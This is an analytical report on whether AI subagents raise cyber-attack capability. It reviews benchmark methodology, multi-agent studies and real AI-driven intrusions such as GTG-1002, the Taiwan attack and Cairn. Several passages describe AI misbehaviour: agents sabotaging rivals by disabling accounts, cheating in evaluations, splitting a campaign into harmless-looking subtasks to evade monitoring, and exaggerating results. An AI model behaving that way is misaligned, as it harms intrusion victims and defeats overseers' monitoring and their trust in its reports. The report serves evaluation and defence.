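Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a suite of challenges that use real phones, databases and other systems instead of simulations. Each challenge has a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file, but no planted flaw or prescribed route. Models began one phone challenge by surveying components that might provide the access they needed, then examined the code of a few. Subagents could examine these components in parallel, although the work of combining several flaws into a working attack would probably be harder to divide. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved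 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest group, so the suite can still show an improvement.

None of these results measures the gain from delegation, and the published descriptions leave the role of subagents unclear.

| Test | How the evaluators set the budget | Could agents launch subagents? |
|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones" | Up to 100 million tokens per run | Not stated in AISI's posts on the results |
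| *AgentCyberRange* | 150 steps for web tasks, 500 for intrusions, and two hours for either; tokens recorded but not capped | Not stated |
| FrontierCyber | A time or token limit fixed for each challenge, with no figures published | Not stated |

The omission matters most for *AgentCyberRange*, which ran the models inside commercial coding agents that can delegate. It tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, which at that time launched subagents only on explicit request, and the published task instructions contain no such request. It tested Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, which leaves more of the choice to the model. If the default settings applied, GPT-5.5 probably worked alone, while Claude Opus 4.7 may have had help. The 500-step limit is also ambiguous when a model uses subagents, because their steps might or might not count towards it. The researchers recorded every model call, so they could probably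 settle the question from their logs.

### What a time horizon leaves out

METR, a research non-profit, summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. AISI has estimated time horizons at 80% success. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

Human working time doesn't show whether a task can be divided. A twenty-hour task might consist of twenty unrelated one-hour jobs, which twenty agents could do at once, or of twenty steps that have to happen in order. The measure also excludes the model's elapsed time, so finishing in five minutes counts the same as finishing in a day.

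A horizon based on single attempts doesn't show what several attempts would achieve. For tasks at the horizon, one run succeeds half the time, and five independent runs would succeed at least once 97% of the time. Allowing five attempts per task would therefore give the same model a longer horizon. An attacker could also send a hundred agents after a hundred separate two-hour targets. They might do far more damage than one agent could, but the horizon would still be two hours.

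An evaluator could test whether delegation helps by measuring the time horizon with and without a tool for launching subagents, using the same total token budget. The comparison would need many long tasks that a single agent sometimes fails. AISI's suite of short cyber tasks had only six that take a person eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time with 2.5 million tokens, so subagents could not have raised its success rate on them. AISI keeps that token limit low and the scaffold simple so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do.

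### Sample size and runs that affect each other

AISI's results for "The Last Ones" come from ten runs per model, too few to give stable success counts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gave GPT-5.5's score as 2 of 10, and AISI's later post gave it as 3 of 10. If a single agent completed a range in 3 of 10 runs and a group in 6 of 10, that would be weak evidence that the group is better. If the two were equally good and nine of the twenty runs succeeded, a gap at least this wide would still arise by chance about 37% of the time.

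By the standard formula, an evaluator needs about 42 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 30% and 40% takes about 356 runs per condition. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy is $168, so each condition would cost about $7,000 in the first case and $60,000 in the second. A group's run counts as one observation regardless of how many agents took part, and so does each batch of five independent runs.

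Evaluators can get a more reliable answer with less testing by using many different tasks with a few runs of each, and by putting every condition through the same tasks so that differences in difficulty cancel out. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise. Counting partial progress also helps, as Irregular does by placing markers that show when a model has completed part of a task. But ten runs of a 32-step range are still ten observations, not 320, because a run that stops at step 11 also fails every later step.

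Individual runs also vary widely in speed and cost. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, each roughly a third of the median. An evaluator who compared a group's best run with a single agent's typical run could report a threefold speed-up that was due only to chance.

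Excluding failed runs can distort the comparison too. *AgentCyberRange* left 12 attempts at the intrusion tasks out of Claude Opus 4.7's score because the model refused to continue. This may be reasonable for a single agent. But if each agent had an independent 5% chance of refusing, a group of ten would have at least one refusal in 40% of its runs, and excluding all of those runs would discard much of the evidence. Evaluators should decide before testing how to treat refusals and technical faults, and should publish the results with and without the excluded runs.

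All of these calculations assume that runs don't affect each other. *AgentCyberRange* gives each attempt its own workspace and its own copy of the target, then cleans up afterwards. Without such precautions, one agent may change a password that another needs, crash a service they both depend on, or leave a file that helps a later run. Even agents that never exchange information may slow each other down by competing for the same computers or for access to the model. However, separate copies of the target make the test less realistic, because a real attacker's agents would all be working on one network and could get in each other's way or alert the same defenders.

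The message board in the Hugging Face break-in shows that agents can find unplanned ways to communicate. If supposedly independent runs share discoveries, their success rate rises and the gain from delegation looks smaller than it is. One check is to place a harmless marker in every location that one run can write to, including shared storage and package servers, and see whether another run can read it. The evaluator should do this before and after testing, since agents may have opened a new route during the tests.

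Faults in the range can also favour a group. Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. Ten agents are more likely than one to find such a fault, and an orchestrator can then pass it on to the others. AISI has also found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore need to read the transcripts of successful runs as well as failed ones, to check that the group was better at the task and not just at finding shortcuts.

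Finally, the conditions have to run during the same period. Irregular warns against comparing a June run of one model with a September run of another on FrontierCyber, even with the same software versions, because a flaw that was unknown in June may be public by September. If an evaluator tests single agents first and groups three months later, the groups may benefit from information published in between. Alternating between the conditions from day to day avoids this and also spreads temporary faults and slow periods evenly across them.

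## What the comparisons have found so far

None of the main studies of cyber agents runs all five conditions from the previous section. Most compare a new multi-agent system with an older single agent, so the instructions, tools and amount of computing change along with the number of agents. Several research teams also removed one component of their system at a time (ablation), and those trials are usually better evidence about delegation than the headline scores.

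### HPTSA and D-CIPHER

The first well-known result, now mainly of historical interest, comes from *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), which tested a system called HPTSA. Its planning agent explores a website, a manager agent chooses which specialists to launch, and each specialist attempts one kind of attack. The test set was 14 real web software flaws disclosed after the training cutoff of the GPT-4 model that HPTSA used. The baseline was a single GPT-4 agent, and neither it nor HPTSA received a description of the flaw.

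HPTSA succeeded in 18% of single attempts, 4.3 times the rate of the single-agent baseline. With five attempts at each flaw, it exploited 42% of the flaws, only twice the baseline's share. The baseline's figures were therefore about 4% and 21%. If each system made 70 attempts in all, the 4.3-fold difference comes from roughly 13 successes against 3.

Each attempt by the team also involved much more work than an attempt by the single agent. In one recorded attempt, HPTSA ran its first two specialists three times each, then called a third. The team's success rate with one attempt (18%) was close to the single agent's with five (21%), so repetition could explain much of the difference between them. The researchers had also given each specialist five or six documents about its kind of flaw. HPTSA's result doesn't separate the effect of delegation from the effects of extra computing and expert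 instructions.

*D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a fair test. In its system for flag puzzles, a planner hands out one task at a time and waits for the result. A new executor takes each task, starting with an empty history, and returns a summary. A third agent, the auto-prompter, looks at the puzzle beforehand and writes the planner's opening instructions. The agents share a budget of $3 per puzzle.

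With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER solved 19% of the 200 puzzles in NYU CTF Bench, while EnIGMA, the best earlier single-agent system, solved 13.5%. The two systems differ in their tools and prompts as well as their number of agents, so D-CIPHER's ablation is a more useful test of delegation. Removing the planner, which left a single executor working from the auto-prompter's instructions, lowered the score from 19% to 14% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 10.5% to 9% with GPT-4o.

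Of the cyber results here, this ablation comes closest to measuring the gain from delegation, but the single agent was at a disadvantage. Under the system's standard settings, an executor stops after 100 rounds and sees only its last five actions and their results, which suits short subtasks better than a whole puzzle. The single agent spent an average of $0.36 on each puzzle it solved, compared with $0.52 for the full system. Chance could also explain the gap, since two equally good systems would differ by five points or more on 200 puzzles about 18% of the time if their results were independent samples. Removing the auto-prompter raised the Sonnet score by three points, though one might expect it to lower the score. The true gain from the planner was probably small and may have been zero.

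Any benefit disappeared when the executors ran a weaker model. A Claude 3.5 Sonnet planner with Claude 3.5 Haiku executors solved 13% of the puzzles at $0.33 each, about the same as one Sonnet executor working alone.

### ARTEMIS on a university network

Puzzles offer little work to divide among subagents, so a real network is a better place to look for an effect of delegation. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had AI agents and ten paid professionals look for flaws in a university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Their own system, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor that launches subagents with instructions written for each task, and a triage module that tries to reproduce every finding before submitting it. The researchers scored findings by technical difficulty and severity, counting only the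 first ten hours of work.

One version of ARTEMIS used a mixture of models as supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the subagents. It found 9 valid flaws and came second overall, ahead of nine of the professionals. Another version used GPT-5 throughout and came seventh. Since Lin and colleagues also ran GPT-5 in two other scaffolds, the model stays constant in this comparison:

| Scaffold, all with GPT-5 | Submissions | Valid | Total score | Time before stopping |
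|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | Ran for 16 hours, first 10 counted |
| Codex | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | Under 20 minutes |
| CyAgent | 5 | 4 | 19.4 | Just under 2 hours |

The last column weakens the case for delegation considerably. Thirty consecutive Codex runs would have fitted into the ten hours, but nobody tried that. ARTEMIS can keep working because it maintains notes and a task list and compacts its history, which a single agent could also do. Lin and colleagues leave ablations of the architecture to future work, so the study measures only the scaffold as a whole. The gap between the two ARTEMIS versions was also larger than any gap in the table. The mixed-model version scored 95.2, though it cost $59 an hour, compared with $18 for the GPT-5 version.

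Claude Code resembles ARTEMIS most closely in its ability to delegate, but it refused the task and found nothing, so its result doesn't show what its subagents could have achieved.

The transcripts contain some direct signs of useful delegation. When a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately launched a subagent to investigate it while the main search continued. It ran 2.8 subagents at a time on average and 8 at the peak. One of the professionals, by contrast, noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. But ARTEMIS also tended to submit a finding and move on. It reported minor faults in one remote-control tool but missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found, partly because it couldn't operate a graphical interface.

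On the Cybench puzzles, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6% and CyAgent with GPT-5 solved 45.9%, a difference of about one puzzle. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. They did not expect a large gain because they think the scaffold improves planning in complicated environments but does not add to the model's security knowledge.

### Co-RedTeam and what ablations remove

*Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reported a large gain on the same puzzles with a system, built mainly at Google, that gives separate agents fixed roles. In the first stage, one agent looks for flaws and another criticises its findings. In the second, a planner proposes each step of an attack, a validator checks the command, an executor runs it and an evaluator interprets the result. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system solved 59.1% of Cybench, compared with 31.8% for the best single agent using the same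 model. On CyberGym it scored 31.5%, compared with 16.9% for the best of the other systems.

He and colleagues used the same model for every system but ran each rival with the configuration from its original paper, so the token budgets probably differed. Co-RedTeam and the two main single agents each took about six minutes per puzzle. People also decided in advance how to divide the work, so the result isn't evidence that the model can delegate by itself.

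The ablations help explain why this result differs from the one for ARTEMIS. In the table, the HPTSA figures are success rates per attempt, calculated from the published ratios, and the Co-RedTeam figures are for Cybench.

| System | Component removed | Success before and after | Could a single agent have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPTSA | Documents for the specialists | 18% → 9% | Yes |
| HPTSA | Specialists, replaced by one general type of agent | 18% → 9% | Their instructions, yes |
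| HPTSA | Planning, with specialists called at random | 18% → 1% | It could plan, but not launch agents |
| D-CIPHER | Planner | 19% → 14% | It could plan, but not launch agents |
| Co-RedTeam | Feedback from running commands | 59% → 18% | Yes |
| Co-RedTeam | Tools for browsing code | 59% → 48% | Yes |
| Co-RedTeam | Memory of earlier tasks | 59% → 50% | Yes |
| Co-RedTeam | Validation of commands | 59% → 52% | It could check its own commands |

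The components that mattered most to Co-RedTeam don't need a second agent. Its memory, for example, began with items based on human experts' experience and grew from task to task, giving it expert instructions and practice that the systems it was compared with lacked. The puzzle score also rose as He and colleagues allowed more rounds of planning and feedback, up to about 17 rounds with Gemini 2.5 Pro. One would expect this from retrying after a failure. The paper lacks an ablation in which one agent does all the jobs with the same tools, memory and feedback.

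The version of HPTSA that used random specialists did worse than the single GPT-4 agent, which suggests that launching more agents achieves little unless something directs them well. But the test covered only 14 flaws, so the drop may amount to just a dozen successes, and the random version apparently also lost the planner's exploration of the website.

### CTFExplorer: many targets at once

In *CTFExplorer*, Rani, Milner and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents choose where to focus their effort, which single puzzles don't measure. They put 40 vulnerable web services on one machine and didn't tell the agents which flaws to look for. A first stage finds the services, then several chains of agents explore them in parallel. Each agent passes its findings and failures to the next through a supervisor. The best of six models, Gemini 3 Pro, captured 11 of the 40 flags. The study had no single-agent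 baseline, so its scores don't show whether the chains helped.

Rani and colleagues did vary the limits, allowing up to 10 agents per service with $0.15 each, 7 with $0.30, or 4 with $1.00. Neither more agents nor more money per agent steadily improved the results of GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. The solve rates warrant caution, because GPT-5.2 is reported to have solved 55% to 62.5% of services in this analysis but to have captured 7 of 40 flags (17.5%) in the main results.

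Rani and colleagues also found that solved services received between 1.2 and 1.9 agents on average, and unsolved ones between 3.8 and 9.3. They conclude that extra agents mostly prolong failure. But the system stops launching agents at a service once it has the flag, so unsolved services would accumulate more agents even if every additional agent were useful.

One chain succeeded late. The first GPT-5.2 agent suspected a flaw, the next four confirmed it and mapped the filter protecting it, and the sixth got past the filter using an idea that a critic agent suggested. The six agents spent $4.05 in total. Rani and colleagues note that no single agent could have solved the service on its reduced budget, but this is a weaker test than a comparison with one agent given the full $4.05.

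### Anthropic's 45 cooperating agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) contains the most informative comparison so far, although it concerns peer coordination rather than delegation. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and a virtual machine each, and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to different sections of the code, as it does when scanning open-source software in its own security work.

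With Claude Mythos Preview in both cases, the results were as follows:

| Method and code counted | Flaws | Tokens | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents, core code | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |
| Group of 45, all code | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Group of 45, core code only | about 133 | 27 million | about 4.9 |

The group found almost 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents, but it used about four times as many tokens, so it found about three times as many per token. Anthropic had told the independent agents to look in each project's core directories, while the group could search wherever it expected flaws to be easiest to find. Roughly half of the group's findings were outside the core code. If only findings in the core code are counted, the group's rate was about 1.5 times that of the independent agents, and Anthropic describes the two rates as comparable.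 Much of the group's apparent advantage therefore came from its freedom to search elsewhere, which independent agents could also be given.

The restricted figure slightly understates the group's rate inside the core code, because it still includes tokens spent elsewhere. If half the tokens were spent elsewhere, the rate inside the core code would be nearly 10 per million. But the group's rate may also be overstated, because Anthropic's chart counts "tokens sampled", which normally means text that a model writes, and so may leave out everything the 45 agents read on the forum. Running both methods on the same code, with a token budget that includes reading, would resolve both uncertainties.

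Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so the group missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite its larger budget and its freedom to search the same code. A defender who replaced one method with the other would lose real findings, and an evaluator who tried only one would underestimate what the model can find. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. If the group found 12 of every 21 flaws in the core code, its 133 findings there would imply a total of about 233, including about 90 that neither method found. Both methods used the same model and probably found the easy flaws first, so the true number is likely to be higher.

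The agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that such coordination will eventually dominate uncoordinated search. The choice of model still mattered a great deal, since a coordinating group running Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

### When agents depend on each other's work

In a vulnerability search, an agent that misses a flaw doesn't damage another agent's work. For a harder test, Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a browser-based fantasy game. Each group had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository, where agents proposed changes that had to be merged into the common version.

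All the games were bad. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their proposed changes, and the drop was steep for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, those two models opened 876 and 980 proposals and merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents shared files and also merged their work.

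Some groups had a chief executive agent, and Anthropic told the other agents in the group to take assignments from it. Other groups had prescribed roles or were only told to form teams. The choice of structure made little difference. The chief executive setup is the closest the experiment comes to delegation, and the result suggests that a title alone doesn't produce good coordination. It is weak evidence against orchestrators in general, because the chief executive didn't launch the other agents and every game was bad, which left little difference in quality to compare.

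Another experiment shows that splitting information among agents can lead to worse decisions. Anthropic distributed facts among four agents so that the facts they all knew pointed to the wrong choice, while facts known to only one agent pointed to the right one. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. An orchestrator faces a similar problem when its subagents each see part of a network and one of them omits the decisive detail from its report.

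In a third experiment, an agent made decisions based on four sources, one of which sometimes gave false reports. As the false reports became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy while the Sonnet models fell to 62%, even though the other three sources contradicted the false reports. An orchestrator may be no better at noticing a subagent's mistake.

Agents that share a machine without a common plan can also obstruct each other. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and didn't tell them about each other. Every model it tested began sabotaging its rivals, for example by disabling their accounts, although 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. Conflicting orders caused the sabotage, so the result doesn't predict how agents with a shared goal would behave, but it adds to the concern about running independent agents on one live network.

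### Copies of one model make the same mistakes

Anthropic also collected examples of agents making identical choices. When 30 agents running the same model started work on a game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code exactly the same name. Two agents picked at random therefore had at least a 35% chance of sharing a name, although the range of possible names was almost unlimited. In another trial, Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other.

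This evidence concerns branch names, which are harmless, and Anthropic didn't measure how often copies of a model overlook the same vulnerability. If the same tendency applies to security work, it would make parallel runs less useful. It would also make checking less reliable, because a subagent reviewing another's work may accept a false result that it would have produced itself, even if it hasn't read the first agent's reasoning. In the vulnerability search, the two methods found largely different flaws with one model, which suggests that different assignments can reduce the duplication.

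Identical behaviour also causes congestion. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, and when they had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. A group of agents scanning a network could overload a service in the same way.

Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models. An evaluator could test this by giving the five parallel runs different instructions or models and measuring how much the success rate rises.

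### When groups beat one agent in other fields

Studies outside security have run better-controlled comparisons. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested a single agent and four kinds of agent group on six sets of tasks, with up to nine models from three companies. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same total step limit, so each member of a group had fewer steps than the single agent.

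The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, a single agent scored 34.9% and a group with an orchestrator scored 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On a planning test in which agents craft objects in the game Minecraft, every kind of group did worse than a single agent, by 50% with an orchestrator and 70% with independent agents. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to whether agents can divide the work. Subagents can research regulations and company filings separately, but a crafting task may take only three steps in a fixed order, so an agent assigned to look up the recipe just adds messages.

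Most of the gain in the finance result came from searching in parallel, and the rest came from the orchestrator's coordination. Agents that never communicated, and whose answers a program joined together, still improved on the single agent by 57%, or about 20 of the 28 percentage points gained.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. Their statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out cases but explained only 37% of the variation in scores, so it is more useful for choosing between arrangements than for predicting the size of the gain.

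Later papers mostly cast doubt on the value of using groups of agents. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compares one agent with a team with separate planning and executing roles. The team's structure raised the success rate by 1.5 percentage points, a difference chance could easily explain. When the team received two to three times as much computing, both succeeded 73.9% of the time.

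Comparisons at small token budgets can be misleading. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions that require several facts. With a requested budget of 100 thinking tokens, a chain of agents scored 46.2% and a single agent 33.3%. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent led by 55.1% to 50.7%. But the models didn't keep to the requested budget. At the 100-token setting, the chain wrote an estimated 753 tokens of visible text and the single agent 197, so the chain's lead there may reflect the extra writing.

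*PACE* (2026) sets out why a fixed budget works against groups. If $K$ agents communicate over $T$ rounds with $B$ tokens in total, and agent $k$ uses $C_k$ tokens on instructions and repeated messages, the amount left for each agent in each round is

$$B_{\text{eff}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{B - \sum_{k=1}^{K} C_k}{K\,T}\right)$$

If five agents share 50 million tokens over four rounds and each loses 2 million to this overhead, each has 8 million left, or 2 million per round. A single agent with the same overhead has 48 million for its whole run. The smaller allowance matters most when every agent needs to understand the whole problem. It may be enough if each agent needs to understand only a fifth of the problem.

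The orchestrator's context window also limits the number of subagents. According to *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), an agent that can read $W$ tokens can combine at most $W/m$ reports of $m$ tokens each. A 200,000-token window can therefore hold 5,000-token reports from at most 40 subagents, and fewer once the orchestrator's own notes are included. Larger groups need shorter reports or an extra layer of agents to combine reports, and either can lose details.

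A single agent can also gain some of the specialists' advantages. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) tests an agent that selects from a library of stored instructions, or skills, instead of calling specialist agents. The agent came close to multi-agent performance with far fewer tokens, until the library grew too large and contained easily confused skills. HPTSA had only six types of specialist, so one agent with all their documents would have been a reasonable baseline.

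### Does the split between divisible and sequential tasks hold for cyber work?

Kim and colleagues used one benchmark that includes some security work, Terminal-Bench, which also covers system administration and machine learning. Independent agents did 2% better than a single agent, and groups with an orchestrator did 19% worse. These results are weak evidence about attacks, because the researchers tested each arrangement on only 20 tasks per model and the published averages combine security with the other tasks.

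The cyber studies partly support the pattern that delegation helps more when work divides easily. ARTEMIS did better than other GPT-5 scaffolds on a network of 8,000 machines but no better on single puzzles, although its longer running time could explain its advantage on the network. Anthropic's vulnerability search divides even more easily, and independent agents achieved much of the coordinated agents' rate, as they did in the finance tests.

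Sequential work fits this split less well. D-CIPHER scored slightly higher with its planner, even though the planner runs only one executor at a time and so gains nothing from parallel search. In the Minecraft test, by contrast, groups did worse on sequential work. Udeshi and colleagues point to puzzles with encrypted files or disassembled programs, where one executor can read the long outputs and summarize them. For such work, the volume of text at each step may matter as much as whether the steps must be done in order.

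The Minecraft losses may therefore be a poor guide to long intrusions. A three-step crafting task fits easily into one context window, so delegation can only add overhead. A 32-step attack can produce far more output than one context window can hold, so a subagent's fresh context is useful even when the steps must happen in order. But each handover can lose a password or odd configuration that a later step needs. Rani and colleagues tested agents on two attacks that required breaking into a public service to reach a hidden one. The best models captured 2 of the 5 flags, but the study had no single-agent run for comparison, so it is unclear whether the handovers helped or hurt.

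Newer models could make delegation more or less useful. The strongest models Kim and colleagues tested were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Current models score well above the 45% mark on many flag puzzles, so extra agents should now add little there. But newer models also appear to coordinate better, judging by Anthropic's tests with shared code and divided information. Delegation is most likely to still help on long cyber ranges and hard real-world targets, where a single agent still sometimes fails. None of these studies compares single agents with delegating agents on such tasks at equal budgets.

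## What subagents did in real intrusions

Real attacks show what people use groups of agents for and how well those groups work outside a test. They can't provide the missing comparison, because an attacker has no reason to repeat a break-in with a single agent.

A group of agents could give an attacker breadth (attacking more targets at once), speed (finishing the same attack sooner) or depth (reaching something that one agent could not have reached, such as a protected system at the end of a long chain of steps). Breadth exposes more organisations to attacks that were already possible, and speed leaves defenders less time to respond. Depth is the most troubling for an evaluator, because it puts at risk systems that a single agent's test score would suggest are safe.

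People set the goals in all the cases below, unlike in the Hugging Face attack, which no person directed.

### GTG-1002: espionage with Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic caught a hacking group, which it calls GTG-1002, using Claude Code. Anthropic investigated for ten days and, in a report that November, assessed with high confidence that the group had Chinese state backing. According to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025), the group attacked roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

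The operators ran groups of Claude Code instances, some as orchestrators and others as subagents. Sources differ on who divided up the work. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson) says that Claude broke the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude subagents carried out, and that this helped hide the campaign's purpose from Anthropic's monitoring. BNO News says the hackers divided the tasks. Both accounts could be right if people designed the scheme and Claude filled in the details, but only Anderson's version would show a model dividing up an attack by itself. Neither source gives the number of agents.

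People still made a few important decisions. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that they stepped in only at a handful of critical points, according to Realtid's *"Ett knapptryck"*. They also had to check the agents' results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* concludes that this checking slowed the campaign and was one of the practical barriers to attacks without human involvement.

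Anthropic's best-known figure is that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign. Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack* quotes a passage of the report that applies this share to "tactical operations". BNO News describes it as 80% to 90% of the work that human hackers normally do, which is a bigger claim. A count of operations gives a single scan the same weight as the choice of a target. If agents ran 900 commands and people made 100 decisions, the agents' share would be 90% even if people had made every choice that mattered. The figure also does not measure the value of subagents, since one agent working alone could carry out the same share.

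Outsiders would struggle to check Anthropic's account, because it is based on the activity of Anthropic's own users and doesn't name the organisations that the group broke into. Anthropic also makes the model involved, and used the report to argue that defenders need such models too. The account may still be accurate, but a risk assessment should treat the 80% to 90% figure as one company's estimate.

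### Taiwan: up to eight subagents in 12 waves

On 12 August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream described an attack by AI agents on an unnamed Asian government. The Financial Times identified the target as Taiwan. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that on 13 August a Taiwanese ministry confirmed an AI-driven attack and said it had fully investigated the sources, methods and scope.

This case has the clearest division of labour. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, the attackers built their system on two open-source agent platforms, Hermes and OpenClaw. It ran up to eight subagents at a time, each with its own target or technique. The attack came in 12 waves over about four days. Exploring ChatGPT, a newsletter, adds that Dream saw 17 subagent labels, A to Q. It describes one subagent checking another's findings and a third researching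 new methods after a failure, though these examples may be the newsletter's illustrations and not entries from the attackers' files. If the examples are accurate, the attackers had delegated to subagents some of the checking that GTG-1002's operators had to do themselves.

People evidently assembled the system and gave it a first target, but nobody has reported whether they also planned the individual waves. An operator could have read the results and redirected the agents between waves, so the published details don't establish that the system was "fully autonomous", as several outlets call it. Paganini (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*, describes human oversight as minimal and reports that the system changed tactics by itself whenever it got stuck. Some approaches must therefore have failed, but nobody has published a failure rate.

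The main figures agree across accounts, probably because they all come from Dream. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that the agents started from one government portal, mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records. Other details conflict:

- **Number of agents.** Paganini writes that the hackers used eight agents. Eight is the most that ran at one time, and the labels suggest there were more in total.
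- **Dates.** Tenable dates the campaign to 1–4 July. Codekeeper's *Taiwan Hit by AI-Assisted Cyber-Attack Targeting Government Agencies* has the ministry putting the start at 20 July. The ministry may have been giving the date of a later stage or of its own discovery, but neither explanation has any confirmation.
- **Later targets.** Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, writes that the operation "moved into" a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Exploring ChatGPT describes an expansion of reconnaissance, which means surveying targets and not necessarily entering them. Until someone settles the point, it is safer not to count these organisations as breached.
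- **Origin.** An editorial in the Taipei Times (2026) links the attack to China because the attackers' internal communications were in simplified Chinese. The ministry's statement did not mention China, and SecureWorld notes that neither Taiwan nor Dream had confirmed the attackers' origin.

Dream's evidence is unusually good because it recovered the attackers' working files, a 160-megabyte archive of 1,395 files. But an agent's notes may overstate what it achieved, and GTG-1002's agents did exaggerate their results. Taiwan has confirmed that an attack took place, but the counts of accounts and records still depend on Dream's reading of the files.

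### October 2026: more than 100 companies

Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, first investigated this case in *Inside Cairn* (2026). He searched the internet for control panels that attackers had left open to anyone. He found more than 20 that he judged malicious, all running Cairn, a free program that sets AI agents to work on a problem. Fourteen appeared to belong to one Chinese-speaking operation with over 1,100 attack projects.

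A Cairn project has a starting point and a goal. The agents post each discovery, called a fact, on a board that every agent on the project can read, and then decide what to try next. The operator can also post hints there. The agents working on one target therefore seem to coordinate largely as peers, through the board. Cairn's author designed this cycle, and the operator chose the targets. Fagerland thinks the operator automated much of the work of feeding them in. In one typical task, the targets were shopping websites in four countries. The number of agents remains unknown because Fagerland describes projects and panels rather than individual agents.

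Reuters reviewed the panels independently, and NDTV published its story as *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*. The operator began on 25 September and described the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had breached over 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. About nine in ten attempts failed, and successful ones typically took around 23 hours. Báo Gia Lai's *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website* reports that some tasks ran for more than five days.

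Fagerland estimated that the tokens cost about $5,000, or $50 per success. The total works out to only about $4 per site attempted, so a 90% failure rate would matter little to the attacker. NorForge cautioned that it had no actual usage data, and the estimate excludes the operation's other costs.

The victims' statements support the main account but suggest that some of the break-ins were limited. SharkNinja, a maker of home appliances, said the attack hit a separate site that held only product support information. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. Two smaller businesses acknowledged break-ins, and the engine maker Cummins said it was investigating. Most of the listed victims didn't reply, so for many of the 100 the evidence is what the panels recorded. Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker took.

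The intrusions may also have involved more than one hacker. Reuters writes about a single person, whereas Fagerland describes a cluster of activity and at one point a group. Shared targets, language and instructions link the panels, but several people working together could also produce these similarities.

### Two other operators who used Cairn

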